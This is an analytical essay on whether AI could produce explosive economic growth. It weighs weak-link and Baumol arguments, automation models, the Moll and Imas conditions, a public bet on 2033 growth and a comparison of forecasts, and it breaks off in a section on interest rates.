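Suppose half of an economy's workers write software, the other half care for patients, and the elasticity of substitution between software and care is 0.5. Output per worker grows by 10 percent a year in software and not at all in care. At first the economy grows by 5 percent a year. As software gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of spending falls and workers gradually move into care. After 20 years, software accounts for 28 percent of spending and the economy grows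 by 2.8 percent a year. After 40 years, software accounts for 13 percent of spending and the economy grows by 1.3 percent a year, even though output per worker in software is still growing by 10 percent a year.

The Australian economist John Quiggin made a similar argument about the singularity in 2005 and reissued it in October 2026. He argued that cheaper computing adds less to growth as computing's share of spending falls. If a country spends 4 percent of its income on computing and the price drops by a quarter, the country saves 1 percent of its income. Once computing takes only 1 percent of income, the same price cut saves 0.25 percent.

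The history of computers fits this well. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. That share has since fallen to 3 percent, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

AI is at an earlier stage, and its share of spending is still growing, so Quiggin's argument doesn't yet apply to it. But the 1990s show that a technology's share can rise for years while it spreads and then fall once most people have as much of it as they want. If demand for AI keeps growing faster than its price falls, its share will keep rising and the argument will fail.

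The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015 whether the data showed any sign of a coming economic singularity. His main question was how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can do so easily, capital's share of income should rise and growth should accelerate. The data passed two of his seven tests, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Jones and Tonetti's figures show that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as we would expect before a singularity. But growth in income per person has stayed close to 2 percent a year, and computers' share of income has fallen. These figures end before most of the spending on AI, so they are better evidence about earlier computers than about current models.

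Baumol's effect can also keep wages up while machines take over nearly all tasks. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Eventually people do almost nothing, yet growth is steady and labour still earns about two thirds of all income. The few tasks left to people are essential, and they are expensive because everything else has become cheap. If machines take over tasks too quickly relative to the rate of investment, nearly all income can instead go to the owners of capital.

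### What free software and free thinking would add

Jones and Tonetti use the same mathematics to ask what would happen if AI became infinitely good at one part of the economy. If that part accounts for a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3.

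They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assign half of that, or a third of GDP, to tasks a remote worker could do on a computer. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar result from that essay. Output rises by 19 percent if AI replaces all cognitive labour and such labour accounts for half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that answer when σ is 0.2.

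These numbers are so small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining physical jobs, doubling the labour available there, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19 on Jones and Tonetti's figures. It would rise further if some of the extra output went into new machines and buildings, or if AI's cognitive work led to better technology for physical work. A gain of a fifth is therefore a reasonable guess at the immediate effect, but it is probably far too low once people have changed jobs and firms have invested.

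The software example covers only what cheaper software would add where people already use software. AI can also do work that people now do themselves, and the value of that work is counted in their wages, not in software's 2 percent.

### Seventy years of automation

Machines already do most of the tasks that people did in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33 percent of long-standing tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Yet income grew about as fast at the end of that period as at the beginning.

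A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a worker would have. By one set of estimates, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. The same estimates imply that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

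On this account, a revolution in one technology can leave the growth rate unchanged because better machines raise output but also make the tasks they perform cheap and therefore less important. Growth continues only if machines keep taking over new tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of tasks left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

That number is uncertain because it comes from ChatGPT. In what they call their "heroic measurement", Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation may have contributed far less to past growth than they conclude.

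Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. They estimated that gain at 19 percent in a January 2026 version of the paper, two months earlier, so the details are unsettled. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

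Jones summed up the results in a February talk as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He believes AI will change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He and people who expect a singularity disagree mostly about how many decades it will take.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" gives one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. An earlier study suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments with chatbots implied a saving of about 27 percent in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half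 of total costs, so these fall by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Evidence from 2026 would change the estimated share of tasks most. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of when firms would find it worthwhile to build computer vision systems to inspect images. Trying a general-purpose model costs a firm much less. Nearly a quarter of American firms already report using AI, although most use it lightly.

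The evidence on labour savings is mixed. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, merged changes roughly doubled, which corresponds to a labour saving of 50 percent per change. But Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised finished software releases by only 30 percent, a saving of 23 percent per release, which is slightly less than Acemoglu assumed for the whole economy.

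The table shows the results of his method with different inputs. Only the first row is his. The 20 percent figure assumes that AI pays off for every task in the original estimate, and the 40 percent figure is the top of Altman's estimated range for the share of today's tasks that AI could eventually perform.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
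|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 4.6% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 23% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 50% | 5.4% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs soon after his paper appeared and estimated 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is ten times his figure and falls between the last two rows of the table.

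Even the last row is far from a singularity. One point of productivity growth, together with the extra investment it brings, eventually adds about 1.7 points to growth in output per worker. Added to the usual 2 percent, that makes 3.7 percent a year, a little below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030. This scenario is a possibility, not a forecast, and the paper also models a substantial and an extreme one.

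Acemoglu's method is useful because anybody can see which assumption produces the result. But it is designed for small changes, and it counts only savings on things the economy already does, which leaves out new products and any speed-up in science. People who expect explosive growth think most of the gain will come from these two sources, so changing the inputs in the table can't test their view.

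### Does extra intelligence run out of uses?

Growth could also stay modest if additional intelligence is worth less and less, even at tasks that AI can do. Noah Smith discussed this possibility on his blog Noahpinion in July 2026, after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. He was struck by how little else had changed. People still went to work, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable.

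The AI researcher François Chollet has suggested that intelligence has an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important questions involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that experts are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

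For example, if a biased coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. A superintelligence that sees only the past results can't do better. Many real systems are even harder to predict, because a tiny error in measuring their present state grows into a huge error in the forecast. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, adds that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but does not supply new ones.

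In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. He lists several factors that can make the gain small, including slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. But he expects that, over time, intelligence will be used to get around many of these obstacles, for example by designing better experiments.

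Diminishing returns and weak links can look the same in growth statistics but call for different remedies. A hospital might have an AI that makes perfect diagnoses but too few nurses to treat the patients. The shortage of nurses is a weak link, and robot nurses would remove it. In another hospital, the AI might diagnose no better than a good doctor because the blood tests contain too little information. This is a case of diminishing returns to intelligence, so a better blood test would help, but a more intelligent AI or a robot nurse would not.

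The mathematical results of 2026 rule out a general ceiling on intelligence near the human level. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because a mathematical question usually contains everything needed to settle it, while a company deciding whether to enter a new market doesn't start with all the information it needs. It is plausible that people are already near the limit of how well such decisions can be made, but nobody has yet measured where that limit lies.

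Smith gives three reasons why AI could raise productivity a great deal even if it never becomes much wiser than people. First, companies can make more copies of it, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Second, he thinks AI could learn know-how that nobody has written down. For example, the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines, and its skill is spread across many employees who each know different tricks. With enough cameras and sensors, an AI might learn these tricks and suggest improvements much faster than a workforce can. Third, he suspects that some parts of nature and society follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but not for a machine, as human language seems to.

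The argument about copies is the strongest, because it requires no new discovery. Even if greater intelligence adds little, a million more workers of ordinary intelligence could add a lot. But they would produce more of what AI can already do, which would make the remaining weak links, the tasks AI can't do, more important.

### The list of weak links gets shorter

People who expect explosive growth reply that the weak links will not last. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic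 growth. The blog also predicts general-purpose robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

Bayesian Investor rightly objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of recent AI. AI has since become able to do many more cognitive tasks. But the forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and robots cannot practise wiring a house as cheaply as a model practises programming. Smith observes that AI matched mathematicians before it matched truck drivers. Long-distance trucking employs slightly more Americans than a decade ago.

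Automating a task also does not eliminate the job it belongs to. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that radiologists are now more numerous and better paid than they were then. Reading scans is only part of their work, and when a machine speeds it up, the rest becomes more valuable.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a stronger objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes that new ideas improve the machines for all tasks together. In practice, inventors favor the work that pays most. Baumol's effect makes the remaining tasks expensive, so the reward for automating them rises as everything else gets cheaper. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment, and separating progress in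 AI from progress in general. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

High rewards attract effort but don't guarantee success. Schools, hospitals and builders have been expensive for a long time, and attempts to automate them have achieved little. AI might change that by giving inventors a new tool for these problems. According to Aghion and colleagues, a superintelligence that improves only cognitive work has a modest direct effect on output, because physical tasks remain essential. But if it can also speed up invention in physical work without meeting a limit of its own, output can explode as well.

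Some weak links are physical constraints rather than human labour. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor agrees that constraints such as energy will still slow growth after 2030. These constraints are less binding than a shortage of people, however, because a country can build more power plants and mines with its existing output.

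Jones and Tonetti's estimates show roughly how quickly the list of tasks left to people would have to shrink for growth to speed up. They find that almost all past growth came from machines. With σ at 0.3, this means growth of about 1.4 percent for every 1 percent of the remaining tasks that machines take over. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which gives growth of 2.4 percent. For growth of 10 percent, they would have to take over about 7 percent every year, and for 30 percent about a fifth. At the faster pace, the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023 would fall below 2 percent within a decade. AI would have to take over most of nursing, teaching and construction in that time, as well as office work.

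AI might instead take over half of the remaining tasks and then no more. If there were enough machines to do those tasks and the displaced workers moved to the other half, output would rise about 2.7-fold. If this took five years, output would grow 22 percent a year before returning to a much slower rate. If it took 20 years, growth would be about 5 percent a year.

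## What would double-digit growth require, and who expects it?

The weak-link calculations mostly treat automation as raising output once. They leave out what people do with the extra output. If people invest part of it in more machines, and those machines do work that used to need people, output can grow again the next year without more workers. This is the strongest economic argument for explosive growth, and economists on both sides accept its logic.

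### Machines that replace workers

Suppose a country has a fixed number of workers, and 1 percent more capital (machines, buildings and equipment) raises its output by 0.4 percent. Doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and adds another 32 percent, but the country also has more equipment to maintain. Eventually all its savings go into repairs, and growth from adding capital stops.

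If machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines doubles output. Growth can then continue indefinitely at

share of output saved × yearly output per dollar of machinery − depreciation.

This need not be fast. The United States currently has about 40 cents of yearly output for each dollar of capital. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. At the same saving and depreciation rates, 30 percent growth would require each dollar of machinery to produce $1.75 a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and are very cheap relative to what they produce.

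Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap. In their model, society invests part of its savings in AI workers, each as productive as an average American worker, and the rest in ordinary capital. Technology never improves. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that the actual cost is also $15,000, based on the 2023 price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs.

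Their formula assumes that machines lose far less than 30 percent of their capacity a year. The table applies the formula to other costs, then shows what happens if AI hardware loses 20 percent of its capacity a year and other capital loses 5 percent.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth with negligible wear | Growth with faster wear |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65% a year | 50% a year |
| $15,000 | 30% | 15% |
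| $50,000 | 13% | None |

Nobody knows which row is right. The $15,000 buys hardware with a brain's worth of computing power, but an AI nurse or builder would also need a robot body, and its software would have to be as efficient as a brain. On the other hand, if the price of computing has fallen 30 percent a year since 2023, the same hardware now costs about $5,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens if technology improves, using the estimate by Bloom and his co-authors that 1 percent more research eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. If machines do all the work, including the research, doubling their number doubles output directly and also raises productivity by 25 percent (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25), so output grows 2.5-fold. Growth accelerates because output more than doubles when inputs double.

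In this version, inputs that people cannot make more of, such as land, could stop the acceleration only if their weight in production exceeded 32 percent, and it is much lower today. But if other inputs cannot easily replace them, their weight will rise as everything else becomes plentiful, so they could stop an acceleration that had already begun.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* finds their review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method.

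### Growth of 20 percent from 30 percent of tasks

These models assume that machines can do nearly everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, an Epoch AI model in which growth takes off much earlier. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated somewhere between 50 and 70 percent.

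GATE includes weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. By the formula for weak links, making 30 percent of tasks free would multiply output by at most 2.5 if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. An economy growing 20 percent a year would take five years to reach that limit. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the limit is about 1.7, reached in less than three years. Growth can therefore be very fast for a few years while AI takes over the first 30 percent of tasks, but it can't stay that fast unless AI keeps taking over more or people keep adding capital.

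Growth in GATE is fast largely because investment is so high. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI if it could do all their work. Investors in the model anticipate this and put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is about 34 times what the four largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The investment pays for a huge number of digital workers, and better chips and algorithms increase that number further.

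GATE also leaves out delays in adoption, the robots that manual work would require and the power of dominant firms to restrict output. In its standard version, displaced workers change jobs without difficulty. With these settings, the model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

They therefore tried three more pessimistic assumptions: that AI companies capture only part of the benefit from their research, that investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, the model still predicts growth of 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. That is about the highest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

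Potlogea and Ho suspect that the world is investing too little in AI, though they admit they cannot explain why real investment is so far below the model's optimal level. Another explanation is that investors see obstacles that GATE omits. If so, its growth forecasts are also too high, because most of the growth depends on that investment. GATE also omits general improvement in technology and an intelligence explosion in software alone, and these omissions make its forecasts lower. GATE is good evidence that weak links do not rule out double-digit growth, but poor evidence about when such growth might come.

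### Five conditions

Moll and Imas, who call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, argue that it would require five things at once:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
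5. Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Meeting some of these five conditions would probably make others more likely. An AI cheap and reliable enough to automate the whole economy would probably be good at research too, and investors would be eager to finance it. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance that all five conditions hold. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, the result would be only 8 percent, which is correct only if the conditions are independent.

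The first condition depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. The second is the weak-links problem from the buyer's side, since people may shift their spending to things that machines cannot supply. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, points to "relational" services, whose value depends partly on a human providing them, such as ballet, where people may want a human ballerina however well a robot dances.

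Patel doubts that such services can be a large part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. He is partly right about measured growth, because GDP counts investment as well as consumption, and people who buy steel for a power station don't care whether a human made it. Output could therefore grow quickly for some time even if consumers spent most of their money on human company, as long as somebody kept paying for more power stations.

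### Who would buy the output?

Workers spend most of what they earn. If machines take their jobs, who will buy what the machines make?

In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, the American economy in 2030 is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to about 45 percent in that scenario, according to Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese report on McCrory's September 2026 discussion at Harvard. If the economy without AI earns $100, workers receive $60 and owners of capital receive $40. With AI it earns $132, of which workers still receive about $60 and owners about $73.

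So workers as a group could buy as much as before but none of the additional output, and many individuals would lose their incomes. The owners would have to spend or invest nearly all of the extra $32, but people with high incomes tend to save a larger share of their income. Those savings support growth only if firms want to borrow and invest them. However cheap robots are, a firm won't build a factory if it doubts anyone will buy the product.

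The best reply is that every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. If owners save more than firms want to invest, interest rates can fall until borrowing becomes attractive, and governments can tax the owners and give the money to people who will spend it. An economy might also use much of its output for years to build chips, power plants and robots, as fast-growing countries have built railways and steelworks. Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the other guest on Patel's programme, also discuss why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

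This reply is persuasive about the long run. In the short run, interest rates may not fall far enough, and governments may take years to agree on new taxes. Investment could also stop suddenly if AI companies' shares crashed. Failure to meet the third condition is therefore more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, but a delay of a few years matters a great deal to a forecast that covers only 10 or 15.

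### Could cyberattacks cancel the gains?

Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker has to break only one link to do great damage. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Even if AI made most goods almost free, an attack that shut down the payment system could stop people from buying them.

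Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun, who analysed the earnings calls of more than 14,000 listed firms, roughly estimate that cyber risk already costs the world $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 percent of output (Marginal Revolution, *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, 2026). In a model by Baksy and Caratelli, cyber risk reduces total output by 1.7 percent, partly because fewer firms start up.

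These losses would prevent explosive growth only if they became far larger and kept growing. If they rose from 1 to 10 percent of output over a decade, they would lower annual growth by about one percentage point. An economy that would otherwise grow by 12 percent a year would still grow by 11. For growth to fall below 10 percent, losses would have to reach about 17 percent of output by the tenth year, nearly the share of output that Americans spend on health care.

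Defenders will also have AI. A software company can use it to find flaws before releasing a program, and the company knows its own code better than an attacker does. This advantage is smaller for hospitals and power companies that run old systems and install security fixes slowly.

Fear of cyberattacks could slow growth more than the damage they cause. A bank that does not trust an AI agent with access to its accounts will keep people in charge of payments, and governments may restrict powerful models after a serious incident. Cyber risk is therefore a weak objection to explosive growth if it only causes direct losses, but a stronger one if it also slows adoption across the economy.

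### Does technology have to explode too?

The fifth condition, explosive improvement in technology, is not strictly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's first calculation holds technology constant, and GATE does not include general productivity growth, yet both can produce 30 percent growth by adding AI workers.

But in GATE, chips and AI algorithms keep improving, which is a form of technical progress. As the cost table shows, adding AI workers brings no lasting growth if each one costs $50,000 and hardware wears out quickly, so AI workers must first become much cheaper. Growth in these models doesn't require progress in anything else, such as medicine, materials or construction.

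Suppose an explosion does have to come from that wider progress, with technology improving by 8 percent a year. Research effort would then have to grow by about 27 percent a year, or 37-fold in 15 years, based on the estimate of 0.32. No society could train human researchers that fast, but AI computing capacity is growing more than threefold a year. If AI could do all the research in every field, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would not be enough to prevent an explosion.

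The word "all" is the obstacle, because drug trials and building new reactors require patients, materials and time, none of which grows threefold a year. Historical estimates cannot show how much AI will reduce these needs. Coey argues that AI may change how research produces new ideas, since it can help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If he is right, 0.32 is too pessimistic. Without evidence from fields outside software and mathematics, his argument is a reason to widen the range of forecasts, not to raise all of them.

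Moll and Imas's case is strongest as a claim about time. None of the five conditions is impossible, and two look less demanding than Moll and Imas suggest. But factories, power plants, clinical trials and new laws each take years, and even a short delay in any of them could push explosive growth past 2041.

### A bet on 2033

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 on Moll's view against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's group wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The four-to-one odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth.

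The bettors measure growth against the highest level that output had reached at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and then returned to 100, the rebound would be growth of nearly 18 percent, but MacAskill's side would not win. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

The 20 percent is the bet's break-even probability, not anyone's forecast. MacAskill's side should accept the bet if they think the chance is higher, and Moll's side if they think it is lower. MacAskill's side may need to think it is considerably higher, because they would collect when most people were much richer and an extra $100,000 mattered less. MacAskill has avoided part of this problem by directing any winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

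Moll could win the bet even if his essay with Imas turns out to be wrong. Growth of 12 percent in 2032 would be the double-digit growth they call extremely unlikely, but it would fall short of the 15 percent in the bet. Explosive growth could also still arrive in 2036 if MacAskill loses.

Output per person is also a doubtful measure of how much AI has improved people's lives. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that although people are generally better off in countries with a higher GDP, the same does not hold across possible futures. Given two random technological paths the world could take by 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. Low growth would therefore be weaker evidence that AI has disappointed, but forecasts of high growth would still have been wrong.

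### The forecasts side by side

Official forecasters expect little change in growth. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Federal Reserve project American growth of under 2 percent a year over the next decade, and that Goldman Sachs expects just over 2 percent. The CBO's projection includes an allowance for AI's effect on productivity, which it added for the first time in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

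Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts in 2026. Respondents predicted major progress in AI but economic growth similar to today's, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). When asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. They also expected only 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force, or about 10 million fewer jobs.

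Even some optimistic economists expect only single-digit growth. One forecast in Cunningham's (2025) collection of growth predictions assumes office workers become 30 percent more productive. Because they produce about 60 percent of output, total output rises by 18 percent. The forecast also adds one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation. Combined with the usual growth of 1.5 percent a year, these gains nearly double output in 20 years, an average of about 3.3 percent a year.

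In Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, AI raises output by 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. If those gains build up evenly over four years, the substantial scenario adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth and the extreme one about 7. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but firms use it for only part of that work.

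Growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, where it rises to 15 percent a year. That scenario assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself, does nearly all knowledge work without supervision, and spreads rapidly through business. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, presented the scenario's $44.4 trillion economy at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank and admitted that the number sounded far-fetched. Growth of 15 percent would make the outcome of the bet very close, because output per person grows slightly more slowly than total output when the population is rising.

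McCrory has given a much lower estimate. He has said that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, speaks of about 10 to 15 percent growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. The phrase could also mean three doublings in a decade, or 23 percent growth a year.

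*AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, gives the highest figures. In its preferred scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even so, the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

| Who | Growth per year | Economy after 15 years at that rate |
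|---|---|---|
| CBO and Federal Reserve | Under 2% | Less than 1.35 times today's |
| Karger's respondents, if AI advances extremely fast | 3.5% by 2050 | 1.7 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4 to 8 times |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15% | 8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | At least 51 times |
| *AI 2040*, for about five years | 100% | 32 times after five years |

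Faster, Please! calls the *AI 2040* numbers absurd and predicts an intense public backlash. It notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout tills to protect jobs, and a society that does that might well resist losing most of its employment in a few years. But a backlash in one country would not stop others from automating, which is why the *AI 2040* scenario depends on an international agreement.

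### Why the forecasts stay apart

The disagreement has persisted despite serious attempts to resolve it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent, and the median AI expert said 25 percent.

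The participants then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would answer. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a second study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

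The essay, by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on assumptions that nobody can check yet. With so little evidence, people reasonably stay close to their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

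History supports different starting beliefs, depending on the period and countries considered. In rich countries since 1950, growth has stayed near 2 percent while electricity, computers and the internet arrived or spread. World output growth, however, rose from 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent in the twentieth, according to Mint's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that an acceleration on the scale he has in mind may therefore be something of a historical norm. He adds that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones.

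Catch-up growth shows that a society can build factories, retrain workers and move people between industries quickly enough to grow 10 percent a year. But the countries that were catching up copied machines and methods that already worked elsewhere, while a country at the technological frontier has to invent them. The long historical acceleration of growth is also a doubtful guide, because it took centuries and has not continued since the middle of the twentieth century.

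Moll and Imas suggest that people who work in AI extrapolate from their surroundings to the rest of the economy. Someone who has watched programming change completely in two years may expect nursing to follow. They also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Economists may also be influenced by what they work with. Coey notes that models fitted to 40 years of data give little weight to the last three to five.

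In Karger's survey, only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts was between scenarios with different levels of AI progress. Nearly all of it was between people considering the same level of AI. This suggests that most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI experts would remain even if they agreed on how capable AI will be in 2030.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the common view that economists simply underestimate the technology. It also supports the claim in Faster, Please! that the two camps mostly converge when they have to make actual forecasts. But people who share a central forecast can still disagree about the chance of explosive growth. Someone who puts that chance at 25 percent and someone who puts it at 2.5 percent can both name 3 percent as the most likely growth rate, yet they should make very different plans.

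### What interest rates imply

If people expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates should already be high, so financial markets offer a way to test those expectations without relying on surveys.

Somebody who expects to be ten times as rich in 15 years has little reason to save now, and may want to borrow against that future income. Firms that expect a boom also want to borrow, so that they can build for it. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, interest rates rise. The usual formula is

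real interest rate = impatience + (how quickly extra income loses its value × growth),

where the real rate is the rate after inflation. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and the middle term is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11. Fear of AI would have a similar effect, because people who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save for old age.

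In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2 percent a year above inflation. Investors as a group clearly did not think an imminent growth explosion was the most likely outcome. This yield is much less useful for ruling out a moderate chance of one. In the table, investors expect the economy to grow either 2 or 10 percent a year for the next decade.

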